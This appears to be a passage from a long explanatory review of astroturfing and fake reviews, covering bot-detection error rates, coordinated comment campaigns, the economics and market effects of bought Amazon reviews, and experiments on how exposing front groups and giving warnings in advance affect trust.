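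Menczer thinks many more networks like fox8 have gone undetected, since more careful programmers would have removed the refusals. He expects that accounts working toward the same goal will still leave patterns in their timing and in how they move through a network, even if no two posts are alike. But researchers need platform data to look for these patterns, and they have lost much of their access to it.

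### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose a government agency receives 100,000 public comments on a proposed rule, and 2% of them are fake. Its software catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of honest comments. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fakes and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest comments, so only 27% of the flagged comments are fake.

When only 2% of comments are fake, honest comments outnumber fake ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the honest ones produces many mistakes. If 20% of the comments were fake, the same software would be right about 82% of those it flagged. Most experiments do not reveal this problem because they use a high proportion of fakes. Half of the hotel reviews were fake, and over a third of the Amazon products had sellers who bought reviews. For nine in ten flags to be correct at the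 2% level, the software must wrongly flag no more than about 0.2% of honest comments. GigaCheck wrongly flagged 0.08% of old peer reviews, which would be low enough, but it misses more machine-written text than MELD does.

The agency does not know in advance how many comments are fake. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) reported that reliable estimates were still hard to obtain even for online reviews. If the agency knows its software's error rates, it can estimate how many comments are fake without knowing which ones, by correcting the flagged total in the same way as for hidden influencer posts on Twitter. The software flags 6.7% of all comments, which implies that 2% are fake. But if it actually flags 6% of honest comments rather than 5%, the same total implies that fewer than 1% are fake.

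An agency that must not discard real citizens' comments therefore cannot delete one just because software flagged it. It could write to all 6,700 people and ask whether they sent the comment. If someone says she did not, her identity was stolen. No reply is much weaker evidence, because if half of the honest people ignored the email, deleting every unconfirmed comment would remove 2,450 of theirs. People who asked a chatbot to improve their letter or copied their union's template would be affected more often, because software is more likely to flag them. It seems safer for the agency to respond to the reasons given in comments, however many people give them, and to check any personal story on which its decision depends.

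He et al. considered whether online shops should ban sellers who buy reviews, but pointed out that a ban would harm anyone falsely accused and tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their competitors to get them banned. They preferred to move suspicious products down in the search results, which removes the benefit of buying reviews and does less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to judge many messages together. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026, PLOS ONE) placed GPT-written messages in real streams of posts and tested several programs for recognising them. The best was RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. Looking for users, periods and topics with many flagged messages then clearly revealed the planted campaigns.

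Combining messages makes detection more accurate. Suppose the agency's software checked five posts from each account and treated an account as automated if it flagged at least three of them. If the errors were independent, this would catch 99% of automated accounts and wrongly accuse only about 0.1% of honest ones. But errors are often not independent, because the same person wrote all five posts, and someone whose style resembles a machine's will be flagged repeatedly. Most people also send an agency only one comment, so it would have to group comments by time or topic, and honest comments in the same group may look alike.

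Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This result is less certain than the one for the planted campaigns, because nobody has a list of which election posts were artificial.

### Coordination without a known sponsor

Accounts can act together without anybody paying them. Journalists from several European public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments on their Instagram and Facebook pages from April 2025 to March 2026. Swissinfo's *Manufactured debate* reported that the largest coordinated group supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Its accounts posted nearly identical texts hundreds of times, and several broadcasters found the same misspelt hashtag, with a small "l" in place of the capital "I" in "Iran". Yet most of the broadcasters thought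 most of these accounts belonged to real Iranians abroad campaigning for a cause they believed in. The journalists could not establish where the misspelt hashtag came from.

tportal's *Stotine komentara u samo jednoj minuti* described 361 identical comments supporting the Iranian government under one post by the German news programme Tagesschau. They appeared within 14 minutes, more than 190 of them in a single minute. Many of the accounts were new, had long numbers in their names and had posted almost nothing else. Kim Stoller, a researcher in Berlin, said the pattern was typical of networks for hire. The pro-Pahlavi comments in the same investigation were spread over hours and several posts.

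Timing therefore helps to distinguish hired accounts from enthusiastic people using a shared template. But even if somebody did hire the 361 accounts, that person or group cannot be identified from the comments alone. It could have been the Iranian government, a private supporter, or an opponent who wanted to embarrass the government.

Investigators can sometimes infer what kind of sponsor a campaign has. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, summarised work suggesting that large and well-disguised campaigns tend to come from sponsors with more resources. Miriam Milzner, one of the researchers, believes that the effort put into the disguise shows how much the sponsor would lose if caught. If so, the sponsors with the most to lose run the campaigns that are hardest to detect. In the earlier formula for a buyer's average profit, *g* − *pc*, the chance of exposure *p* would then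 be lowest where the cost *c* is highest, which weakens the third premise.

Official attributions often remain uncertain too. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Warum der Kampf gegen Desinformation und Lügen im Netz so schwierig ist*, more than 90 videos had targeted over 50 German politicians, and Germany's domestic intelligence service attributed them to a campaign that very probably came from Russia. The public can be much quicker to draw conclusions. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, claims spread that Russian bots had fallen silent, but Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

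### Documents and insiders

To prove who paid, investigators usually need records that the campaign did not intend to publish. In the South Korean case, the laptops connected particular accounts to the secret service, which no analysis of the posts could have done.

Different records show different parts of the arrangement. Suppose a reporter suspects a developer of paying for the two hundred stadium letters. A public-records request to the council may produce the consultant's emails to officials, but not her contract with the developer, because public-records laws generally cover public bodies rather than private companies. A lawsuit could reach the contract through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents. But somebody first needs grounds to sue, and a judge may keep the documents confidential.

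If the developer had paid a citizens' group through a trade association, tax records might reveal the payment. American non-profit organisations publish returns that list many of the grants they make, but the public versions usually leave out donors' names. The reporter might therefore find the payment in the association's return but not in the group's. That would prove funding, but to be a front group, the group must also take direction from its sponsor, and only emails or witnesses are likely to show that.

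Insiders can provide both. If each person who knows about a campaign has an independent 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. This gives some support to the fourth premise, that larger campaigns are riskier for the buyer. But recruits in a large campaign may know only the broker who hired them, so they can expose the campaign but not the sponsor.

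Journalists often start with insiders. Nguyen's BuzzFeed News investigation, *Amazon fake review problem*, described reviewers drawn in by easy money and free products, and invited readers with information to contact her through an encrypted app. Investigators such as He and colleagues could also watch Facebook groups, because a seller that needs hundreds of strangers to post reviews has to advertise for them and cannot be sure who is reading the advertisement.

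## Fake reviews: what they earn and what they do to trust

The best market evidence on whether concealed payment is worth the money comes from Amazon, where researchers have watched sellers buy reviews and followed what happened to the products. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) tracked products that research assistants found in Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. From October 2019 to June 2020, the assistants recorded the dates of the seller's first and last posts about each product, which roughly mark the start and end of a campaign. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, but some long ones raised the average to 23 days.

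The sellers tried to make the reviews look genuine. They recruited only people in the United States who had reviewed products before, and encouraged them to write long reviews with photos. They usually asked recruits to wait ten days after the purchase before posting. They also told recruits to find the product through a keyword search, because a direct link might have alerted Amazon.

These products had typically already been on sale for about five months and had 45 reviews. Their average rating was 4.4 stars, higher than the 4.2 for competing products. Almost none came from well-known brands, which may avoid fake reviews because they have more reputation to lose, or may buy them somewhere more private.

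### What a fake review costs

Suppose a lamp sells for $25 on Amazon and costs $15 to make. The seller recruits a buyer to write a fake review, refunds the $25 and about $1.64 in sales tax, and pays a $0.73 PayPal fee. Amazon keeps an 8% commission on the purchase and passes the other $23 to the seller. The seller therefore loses $4.37 in cash and a $15 lamp, so the review costs $19.37. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it leads to 2.4 extra sales.

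He and colleagues give a general formula for this break-even number when Amazon's commission is 8%. If *m* is the share of the price left after production costs, the seller needs

(1.175 − *m*) / (*m* − 0.08)

extra sales per review. If the lamp cost $20 to make, the answer would be about eight. If it cost a little over $9, one would be enough. A seller who can charge the same price for a cheaper and worse lamp therefore has more reason to buy reviews. About 15% of the products also came with a cash commission for the reviewer, which averaged $6.24 and would raise the break-even number for the $15 lamp to 3.2.

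Cost may also explain why sellers would rarely buy bad reviews for their rivals. They would have to pay the full price of the rival's product and get none of it back from Amazon, and the customers they drove away might buy from another competitor instead.

### Whether the reviews raised sales

In the two weeks after a seller's first post, the product's average weekly rating rose by about 0.11 stars relative to competing products, and its number of reviews per week rose by over 50%. The higher rating faded within a month. The extra reviews and the product's better position in Amazon's search results lasted longer. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20.

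The recruits are customers too, so those four extra sales don't show how many other buyers the reviews attracted. The products had been getting a little under six reviews a week before the campaigns, and in the raw data that nearly doubled. If each additional review came from a recruit who bought the product, the recruits could account for the whole increase in sales, and the seller loses money on each recruit. Sellers also cut their prices slightly and advertised more during the campaigns, which may have raised sales too.

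Amazon briefly deleted far more reviews than usual in mid-March 2020, which allowed a better test. Sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers got almost no lasting increase in reviews, although they had behaved like other sellers who recruited reviewers. He and colleagues used 74 of these sellers' products as a control group for 1,307 others, after matching the two groups on characteristics such as age and number of reviews. Since the recruited reviewers in both groups presumably bought the products, the comparison should cancel out most of those purchases.

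The outcome was sales rank, Amazon's ordering of products by sales, in which a lower number is better. After the first post, products that kept their reviews had a rank number about 31% lower than if they had followed the control products' trend. He and colleagues report 45.5%, which is how far the number expected from that trend exceeded the actual one. Roughly half of the gap arose because the control products lost ground. The products that kept their reviews improved their own rank by about 16%.

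He and colleagues repeated the analysis with imaginary purges four weeks before and after the real one and found no such difference, which supports their interpretation. But the control group was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 45%. The purge also coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns. The analysis adjusts for events that affected all products equally, but lockdowns affected some products, such as webcams and suitcases, differently. It seems safe to conclude that the reviews raised sales, but the size of the increase is less certain.

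### After the campaign

Sales fell once the seller stopped recruiting reviewers. Products with few reviews that had been on sale for less than four months saw a larger rise in sales than others, but it did not last either. This weakens the argument that fake reviews help a good new product attract its first customers, whose honest praise then replaces the fake reviews.

Amazon deleted about 43% of the reviews of the products in the study. It seems to have picked the right ones, because the deleted reviews had more stars, more photos and longer texts than the rest, as the recruiters had requested. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and the average delay was over 100 days. By then most campaigns had ended. Amazon rarely removed the products or banned the sellers, and it did not reverse the products' gains in search position for at least two months.

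Customers could still find out that a product was bad. The share of one-star reviews rose considerably after campaigns ended, and among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, it exceeded 20% two months later. He and colleagues take this as a sign that customers felt deceived. Some of the rise, though, occurs because bought reviews no longer dilute the honest ones. If a product gets twelve reviews a week, including six bought reviews and one honest one-star review, the one-star share is 8%. When the bought reviews stop, the share doubles to 17% even if honest customers' opinions haven't changed.

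The fall in average ratings is better evidence, because ratings ended up lower than when recruiting began. Sherry He and colleagues also trained a program to tell one-star reviews written after a campaign from those written before it. The later reviews more often contained words such as "broke", "disappoint" and "waste money", while the earlier ones were more likely to mention particular products, such as earplugs or milk frothers. The program was right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the complaints had not changed very much.

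Angry reviews suggest that buyers bear a cost, as the third premise requires, and they probably help explain why sales dropped. But a seller who made money during the campaign and then returns to his old level of sales is still ahead, and he can start another campaign or list the product under a new name.

### What fake reviews do to shoppers' choices

Market data cannot show what customers would have bought without the fake reviews. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, tested this with 10,000 people in the UK on a shopping site that resembled Amazon. Participants chose between dash-cams, headphones and cordless vacuum cleaners, then picked one of five equally priced products. They had a chance of receiving their pick for free, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. Which?, the British consumer organisation that funded the research,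 had tested the products and labelled one of each five a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy", but participants did not see these labels.

A control group saw only informative reviews. The other groups saw increasingly elaborate manipulation in favour of the Don't Buy product:

- Inflated star ratings raised the share of people who chose it by 5.8 percentage points, from a little over 10%.
- Gushing written reviews added about 6 points more and took 3.6 points from the Best Buy.
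- Sloppy written reviews, in which the writer might admit to being paid or describe the wrong product, had much the same effect as the gushing ones.

The last result does not fit the first premise well, because some of the sloppy reviews contained something like a disclosure. People in that group were less likely to say they had read the reviews, so many may have noticed only how much praise there was.

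Akesson and colleagues put a value on these mistakes by giving another 1,000 people accurate information about the products and asking what they would pay, using a method that rewards honest answers. Inflated stars and fake texts together cost shoppers about $0.12 for every dollar spent. People who said they did not trust reviews still lost $0.08, compared with $0.13 for those who did. Experience evidently did not protect shoppers, since frequent online shoppers were more affected than occasional ones, though they also spent less time on the task.

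A sixth group saw a warning at the top of the search page that some reviews were false, with tips on how to spot them. In this group, 23% fewer people chose the Don't Buy product than in the group that saw the same manipulated page without the warning, and the financial harm fell by about 44%. But the people who avoided the Don't Buy product moved to the mediocre products and the Best Buy gained nothing, so the warning didn't help them recognise the good product. The warning also appeared seconds before the choice, when people were most likely to use it, whereas a public information campaign would have to reach them earlier.

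### What shoppers believe

The experiment had five products at fixed prices. On a real marketplace, fake reviews also affect prices and the credibility of products whose sellers never bought any. Gandhi and colleagues call the direct effect misinformation, where a product looks better than it is, and the indirect effect mistrust, where shoppers give every rating less weight. Mistrust can do damage even in a market with no fake reviews, if shoppers think there might be some.

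Gandhi and colleagues model a product's quality as the probability that a genuine customer will be fully satisfied. They estimate that this averages 41% for products whose sellers buy reviews and 64% for the others. If half the reviews for a typical product in the first group are fake, about 71% of all its reviews will be positive, and it will look better than a typical product in the second group. The estimates also imply that a shopper who learns that a seller bought reviews should think less of the product than if it had no reviews at all. But paying for reviews isn't always a sign of a bad seller. Gandhi and colleagues cite research on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where sellers could openly reward customers for reviews and the better sellers were the ones who did.

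In a July 2023 survey of shoppers' beliefs, 401 people each saw ten Amazon product pages and stated the probability that each product's seller had bought reviews. An answer of 70% earned 70 cents if the seller had bought reviews and 30 cents if not.

| | Average answer | Researchers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Amazon products that buy reviews | 31% | 19% |
| Probability for products that had bought reviews | 42% | |
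| Probability for products not known to have done so | 39% | |
| Share of a review buyer's reviews that are fake | 38% | 47% |

Shoppers therefore overestimated how many sellers cheat and underestimated how much the cheating sellers did it. More importantly, they could hardly tell which sellers were cheating. In a second survey, most people chose to read the reviews as well, and their average answers for the two kinds of product were 35.2% and 34.8%. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, shoppers were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, which are a poor sign of cheating, and paid little attention to the number of reviews, which is a better one.

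The percentages are less precise than they look. The 19% figure comes from data built around known review buyers, so it does not describe Amazon as a whole. The payment scheme also rewarded extreme answers over honest ones. A person who thinks there is a 40% chance that a seller cheated expects to earn 52 cents by answering 40%, but 60 cents by answering 0%. Most participants evidently did not work this out, but the payments still gave them little reason to report their beliefs exactly. On average, they even thought there was an 11% chance that Amazon's own gift card had bought reviews. The finding that they could not tell cheats from honest sellers is more secure, because these flaws affected both kinds of product equally.

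### Who pays

Gandhi and colleagues combined these beliefs with estimates of how demand responds to prices and perceived quality. They then simulated the marketplace with and without fake reviews, and with and without suspicion, letting sellers adjust their prices each time. The table gives the results from their December 2024 draft, in millions of dollars across the products studied. The figures are changes from a market with neither fake reviews nor suspicion.

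| | Fake reviews, no suspicion | Suspicion, no fake reviews | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' benefit from their purchases | −1.26 | +0.24 | −1.08 |
| Profits of sellers who buy reviews | +4.08 | −0.48 | +3.74 |
| Profits of honest sellers | −2.76 | −1.51 | −4.27 |
| Amazon's revenue | +0.13 | −0.33 | −0.18 |

When both are present, as in reality, sellers who buy reviews sell 25% more units and honest sellers sell 4% fewer. UCLA Anderson Review reported similar figures, 27.2% and 4.4%, from the 2025 version. The median seller who buys reviews can raise its price by $0.23, while the median honest seller cuts its price by $0.06 to compete.

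Shoppers lose about $0.15 each on average, well under 1% of what a typical product costs. This is far below the 12% in the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, mainly because everyone in the experiment faced a carefully promoted poor product, whereas most products on the marketplace come from honest sellers. The simulation also counts honest sellers' lower prices as a benefit to shoppers.

Those lower prices explain the surprising plus sign in the middle column. If shoppers do not quite believe that an excellent kettle is better than a decent one, its maker has to compete on price. Suspicion alone leads shoppers to make many mistakes, but each does little harm because the kettle they pick instead is usually almost as good. In the 2025 version, Gandhi and colleagues concluded more cautiously that price competition largely offsets the harm that mistrust does to consumers. Neither version measures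 the good products that never reach the market because nobody would believe their ratings.

The profit figures apparently do not subtract what sellers spent on reviews. Gandhi and colleagues estimated separately that most sellers who buy reviews recover the cost of one within a few quarters, while only about half of honest sellers would do so within two years. These estimates assume the review stays up, but Amazon deletes many bought reviews within a couple of months. Many bought reviews must therefore lose money, unless the seller has a high margin or keeps the better search position the reviews helped it reach. The heavy traffic in the Facebook groups suggests that buying reviews is profitable overall, though newcomers may keep replacing disappointed buyers.

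The return on fake reviews may also have changed since 2020. Shopping sites now publish AI-written summaries of reviews, and *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* reported that sellers who manipulate reviews gained more in sales rank than their competitors after the summaries appeared.

The simulations also suggest that Amazon has little financial reason to stop the trade in fake reviews. If it quietly removed them all and shoppers remained as suspicious as before, shoppers would gain $1.32 million and honest sellers $2.76 million. Amazon would lose about $0.15 million, because people would no longer overestimate bad products but would still underestimate good ones. It would earn the most if fake reviews remained and everyone trusted them. Based on these numbers, its best realistic policy is to advertise that it is strict and remove just enough fake reviews for shoppers to believe it.

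Gandhi and colleagues wrote in their 2024 draft that fake reviews slightly increase Amazon's revenue overall, but their own results show a loss of about 1%, and by 2025 they had concluded that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. Amazon would then gain from removing them if shoppers noticed and regained their trust. All of these changes are around 1% of Amazon's revenue or less, and the model leaves out shoppers who give up on the site. A company planning decades ahead might therefore reasonably enforce the rules more strictly than the simulation supports.

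The table also shows who loses money when shoppers discount reviews. Moving from the first column to the last adds suspicion to a market that already has fakes. Sellers who buy reviews lose $0.34 million and honest sellers lose $1.51 million. Each group loses about 2% of its profits, because shoppers cannot tell the two apart and discount both alike. Honest sellers lose more in total because there are many more of them. Shoppers get back a small part of the money through lower prices. The sellers who caused the suspicion keep about 92% of the extra profit that fake reviews would have earned them from shoppers who suspected nothing.

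## Who loses trust when a front group is exposed

The exposure of a front group can hurt people who had nothing to do with it, just as shoppers on Amazon who suspected fake reviews discounted honest and dishonest sellers alike. Readers who learn that a company secretly ran a citizens' group may think less of the group, the company, or citizens' groups in general, and they may keep or drop the opinions they took from the group. The claim that bought influence defeats itself depends on how much of the lost trust is trust in the company.

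### The front group and its sponsor

In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007) took 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest through a campaign, one step a week. In the first week, the students gave their opinions. Each then took part on one issue where they already favoured government action: protecting wetlands, controlling drug prices under Medicare (the public health insurance for older Americans) or reducing litter. In the second week, 116 students read a warning about front groups, while the other 88 read an unrelated article about swearing in politics.

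In the third week, everyone read a press release based on the website of a real organisation that Pfau and colleagues classed as a front group. One of these groups was Citizens for Better Medicare, which opposed the price controls. In the fourth week, everyone read a news story that revealed the group's purpose and named a corporate sponsor (Exxon-Mobil, Merck or Pepsi-Cola). The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

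| | Before the campaign | After the press release | After the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action, all students | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Support among students who had read the warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| Support among the others | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press release weakened support for government action and made the front group more credible. It did not significantly raise the credibility of the sponsor, whose role the students did not yet know. The news story then lowered the group's credibility to about two thirds of a standard deviation below its original level, and the sponsor's to about half a standard deviation below.

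This is the clearest experimental support so far for the third premise, since the company ended up with a worse reputation than if it had done nothing. But the students mainly changed their minds about its character. Their ratings of how well managed, innovative and successful the companies seemed ended about where they started. A drug company fighting price controls may be willing to look less honest if doctors keep prescribing its drugs. And if journalists expose only one such campaign in ten, a company loses on average about 0.05 points of credibility per campaign.

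Real audiences would probably react less strongly. Pfau and colleagues acknowledged that students have unusually changeable political attitudes, and that people think more about a message they are handed than one they come across in a newspaper. They measured the damage only once, right after the students read the news story, so it is unclear how long a sponsor's reputation would take to recover.

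### Doubt that outlasts its source

After the front group was exposed, the students who had read the warning supported government action slightly more than they had at the start. Support among the other students, who are more like an ordinary audience, had fallen by 0.38 points and recovered only 0.14. Nearly two thirds of the campaign's effect on them therefore remained, even though by then they thought no better of the front group than the warned students did. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the exposure cancelled the campaign's effect on opinion because average support returned almost to its original level, but that average combines the two groups.

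The remaining gap of 0.24 points is uncertain. Pfau and colleagues did not report a test of it, and with 88 students some of it could be chance. They had also selected students for their favourable attitudes, and people selected for high scores tend to score a little lower the next time. But they selected the warned students in the same way, and those students returned to their original level. The difference between the two groups after the exposure was statistically significant, even after adjusting for initial attitudes.

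Some of the recovery may not be due to the exposure. Every student read the news story, so there was no comparison group to show how far opinions would have recovered in a week as people forgot the press release. In a real campaign, many people who saw the original message would never see the correction. Suppose 1,000 people read the press release and 300 of them later read the news story. If all 1,000 reacted like the unwarned students, average support would still be 0.34 points lower than before the campaign, about nine tenths of the original effect.

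An experiment on climate change also found that fake citizens' groups can create doubt. Boman (2021), in *Examining characteristics of prebunking strategies to overcome PR disinformation attacks*, reports that Cho and colleagues (2011) showed people websites of either astroturf or genuine grassroots organisations. Those who saw the astroturf sites became less certain about the causes of global warming and humans' role in it than those who saw the genuine ones. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the astroturf sites creating doubt and how much from the grassroots sites reducing it. A company that wants to delay regulation does not need people to believe its side if they come to think the question is open.

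Keeping a doubt after learning who paid to spread it is not necessarily irrational. Readers have no reason to rely on an endorsement if they can't trust the endorser, but they can judge an argument for themselves. If a front group argues that price controls would reduce spending on new drugs, the drug industry's funding of the group doesn't settle whether that is true. A news story about the funding gives readers a reason to stop trusting the group, but it doesn't answer the argument. Exposure therefore probably does less damage to front groups that argue a case than to paid reviewers who simply say that a kettle is excellent.

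A more recent experiment also suggests that recognising a source is separate from resisting its claims. Amazeen, Sovacool and colleagues (2025), in *The “Future of Energy”?*, tested 1,045 Americans with a misleading ExxonMobil advertisement. In some cases they added disclosures or first showed a message warning about such claims. The University of Cambridge reported that the disclosures helped people recognise the article as advertising, while the advance warnings helped make them less susceptible to its claims.

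### Warning people in advance

The idea behind these warnings is called inoculation. In the early 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to a disease through a vaccine. An inoculation message starts with a warning that somebody may try to change people's minds, which gives them a reason to prepare. It then presents a weak version of the opposing argument and refutes it, which gives them practice in countering it. The refuted argument can be the same one people meet later ("refutational-same") or a different one ("refutational-different").

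If refuting one argument also protects people against others, a single warning about front groups could work against all of them. Pfau and colleagues tested this with a warning that described how front groups deceive people but did not mention wetlands, drug prices or litter. They attributed the warning to an invented organisation called Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, so they arguably hid its real source as front groups do.

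The warning helped somewhat. After the press release, students who had read the warning supported government action 0.32 points more than the others did, although 0.11 points of that difference had existed from the start. The warning accounted for only about 2% of the variation in students' attitudes at that stage and 3% after the exposure. It made no significant difference to what students thought of the front groups, so the warned students apparently resisted the argument without becoming more suspicious of the people making it.

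Later attempts had mixed results. *Building Resistance to Front Group Stealth*, another experiment, notes that Robertson and colleagues (2010) found no protection from inoculation against front groups.

The evidence is even less encouraging for forged comments on news sites, where an astroturfer pretends to be several ordinary readers. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020) showed forged pro-Russian comments to 2,353 people. The comments changed political opinions even when the researchers had inoculated the readers first. According to a summary by EUvsDisinfo, which tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, inoculation worked only if it refuted the exact argument in the comments, and people soon forgot it.

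In *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, Zerback and Töpfl (2021) measured what readers thought the public believed about the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, Syria's use of poison gas, and interference in the 2016 US presidential election. This is closer to what astroturfing is meant to change. A few forged comments were enough to shift readers' estimates of public opinion in the intended direction. Again, only the refutational-same message gave any protection, and only for a short time.

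If forged comments were going to claim that British agents poisoned Skripal, for example, a refutational-same message would explain why that claim is wrong, while a refutational-different message would address another false claim about the case. The refutational-same message is the one that works, but the forgers could get around it by thinking of a new argument, so a newspaper would have to know which argument was coming, reach its readers before the forgers did, and repeat the message whenever its effect wore off.

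This result is unusual for inoculation. Boman cites a meta-analysis of 41 studies that found no difference between the two kinds of refutation. Forged comments may be an especially hard case, because nothing about them reminds readers of the warning. A short comment from a stranger looks like any other, whereas an organisation with an unfamiliar name and a press release resembles what Pfau and colleagues had warned their students about.

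Warnings can also protect an organisation that is the target of astroturfing. In an experiment with 965 people, Boman tested messages that an organisation might send before a fake grassroots campaign attacked it on Facebook. She reported that the messages reduced the harm when they explained in detail what astroturfing is and what the motive for the campaign was, and when they left readers free to make up their own minds. But an organisation could also use such warnings against genuine critics. A company that expects honest residents to complain about its factory could warn everyone that an astroturf campaign is coming, and the residents would then have to prove that they were not part of one.

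### Secret and open lobbying

Pfau and colleagues compared a sponsor's reputation before and after exposure. A company deciding how to fight a law also needs to compare using a front group with campaigning openly. *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) tested the difference with business students at a German university.

Lock and Seele based their story on a 2013 Swiss referendum on limiting executives' bonuses and severance payments. A public relations agency working for the main business federation had hired students through a job agency to open email accounts under false names and post comments against the proposal as "critical citizens". The federation denied any involvement, and the two agencies said they had acted on their own. Lock and Seele moved the events to an invented country called Ikmania. One version of their story described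 the fake commenters, and the other described a genuine pro-business student association that worked with the business group to argue against the proposal.

After excluding students who had misunderstood the text or answered carelessly, Lock and Seele had 82 usable responses. On a seven-point scale, trust in the organisation averaged 2.82 in the astroturf version and 3.58 in the open version, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Students also rated the organisation as less authentic when it had used fake commenters (3.30 compared with 3.74), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When asked what first came to mind, students who had read about the fake commenters tended to mention money and manipulation.

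The trust penalty is large compared with those in the disclosure experiments. It may reflect the false names as much as the hidden payment, since the story contained both. An openly sponsored campaign was not much trusted either, scoring 3.58, which is below the middle of the scale. An unpopular industry therefore has less to lose by hiding than the penalty suggests. If it is caught, it loses 0.76 points of trust compared with lobbying openly, but if it isn't, its arguments seem to come from ordinary citizens. In the Swiss case, the agencies' statement also offered the federation a way to avoid blame altogether.

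Lock and Seele also asked students how often they thought such practices occurred in Germany. Students who thought the practices were more common trusted the organisation less in both versions of the story, and this accounted for about a tenth of the variation in trust. Lock and Seele suggest that as astroturfing spreads, people will come to suspect genuine campaigns as well. Their data fit that idea but don't establish it, because the researchers did not vary how common the practice seemed and asked about it only after the students had rated the organisation. A student who distrusts business lobbyists would probably give low trust ratings and also guess that lobbyists misbehave often.

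### Distrust of honest groups

In *Poisoning the Well*, Walker and Le (2022) tested more directly whether suspicion spreads. In two survey experiments, participants learned that a local advocacy organisation was a front, for a company in one experiment and for a think tank in the other. Some read that the sponsor had an excellent reputation, some that it had a poor one, and some read nothing about its reputation. Trust in advocacy groups overall, including those that had done nothing wrong, fell significantly in both experiments.

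They attribute the fall in trust to categorical stigmatisation, in which one member's disgrace taints the rest of its category. People normally trust advocacy groups because they assume these groups speak for the citizens they claim to represent. Most people have not looked into who funds a particular group, so they rely on what they believe about advocacy groups in general. When one group turns out to be fake, they lose confidence in that assumption and therefore trust the other groups less.

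Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Suppose a resident thinks it equally likely that 5% or 25% of local groups are fronts, which gives any particular group a 15% chance of being one. If a group she knows turns out to be a front, the 25% figure becomes five times as likely as the 5% figure, and her estimate for every other group rises to about 22%. But this calculation assumes she picked the exposed group at random, whereas newspapers report on groups that turn out to be fronts and seldom on groups that turn out to be genuine. Readers who don't allow for this will become too suspicious, as Amazon shoppers were when they guessed how many sellers bought reviews.

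The overall decline in trust that Walker and Le report covers sponsors of every kind, so it doesn't show whether honest groups suffer less when the sponsor behind a front turns out to be a respected charity or university rather than a company. If they do, people may object mainly to the company, but if the sponsor makes no difference, the deception itself does the harm. A statistically significant decline can also be small, and a participant who has just read about a fake group is likely to be more suspicious than she will be a month later, when a real group asks her for a donation.

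Even a small decline can add up because it affects many groups. Suppose a town has 40 genuine advocacy groups that each raise $50,000 a year, and the exposure of one front group reduces donations to all of them by 2%. Together they lose $40,000. The front group loses no donations, since its money came from the sponsor, who can close it and start another under a new name. The sponsor's reputation suffers if news reports identify it, as they did in the experiment by Pfau and colleagues. There is no common scale for comparing that damage with the honest groups' losses, but the honest groups have no way to avoid theirs.

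They could try to set themselves apart by publishing their donors and accounts. This would help with people who check, but the German students' low trust in open campaigning suggests that disclosing a sponsor earns little goodwill. Groups with no large sponsor to disclose would presumably do better.

The sponsor may even benefit from general distrust if its opponents depend on public trust more than it does. If a council discovers that a developer secretly organised two hundred letters in favour of a stadium, it may start to doubt all letters from residents, including those against the stadium. If the opponents had only their letters, this would hurt them more than the developer, who still has lawyers, a traffic study and meetings with officials. None of these experiments tested whether officials react this way.

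## Whether exposure comes before the decision: four campaigns

A developer who organises two hundred letters in favour of a stadium needs them only until the council votes. If a reporter exposes him a week after the council approves the stadium, people may trust him less, but he already has the approval. The experiments on front groups could not show this because they measured participants' opinions and gave them no decision to make. The table compares four American campaigns that were exposed at different times.

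| | Working Families for Wal-Mart | Net-neutrality comments | Gas-appliance emails | Neighbors for Strong Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who paid** | Wal-Mart | Broadband companies, for about half of the fakes | Unknown | Unknown |
| **What was false** | The group's independence; a travel blog | Nearly 18 million comments | At least three letters, according to the people named on them | At least one draft letter |
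| **Who found out** | Reporters | Reporters and a state attorney general | The agency's staff and reporters | An opponent who tried the software |
| **When** | Funding at the launch, blog ten months later | Fakes before the vote, sponsor's role years after it | Eight months after the vote | A month before the settlement |
| **Sponsor's known loss** | The group's usefulness | No penalty | None | None |

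### A campaign without a deadline

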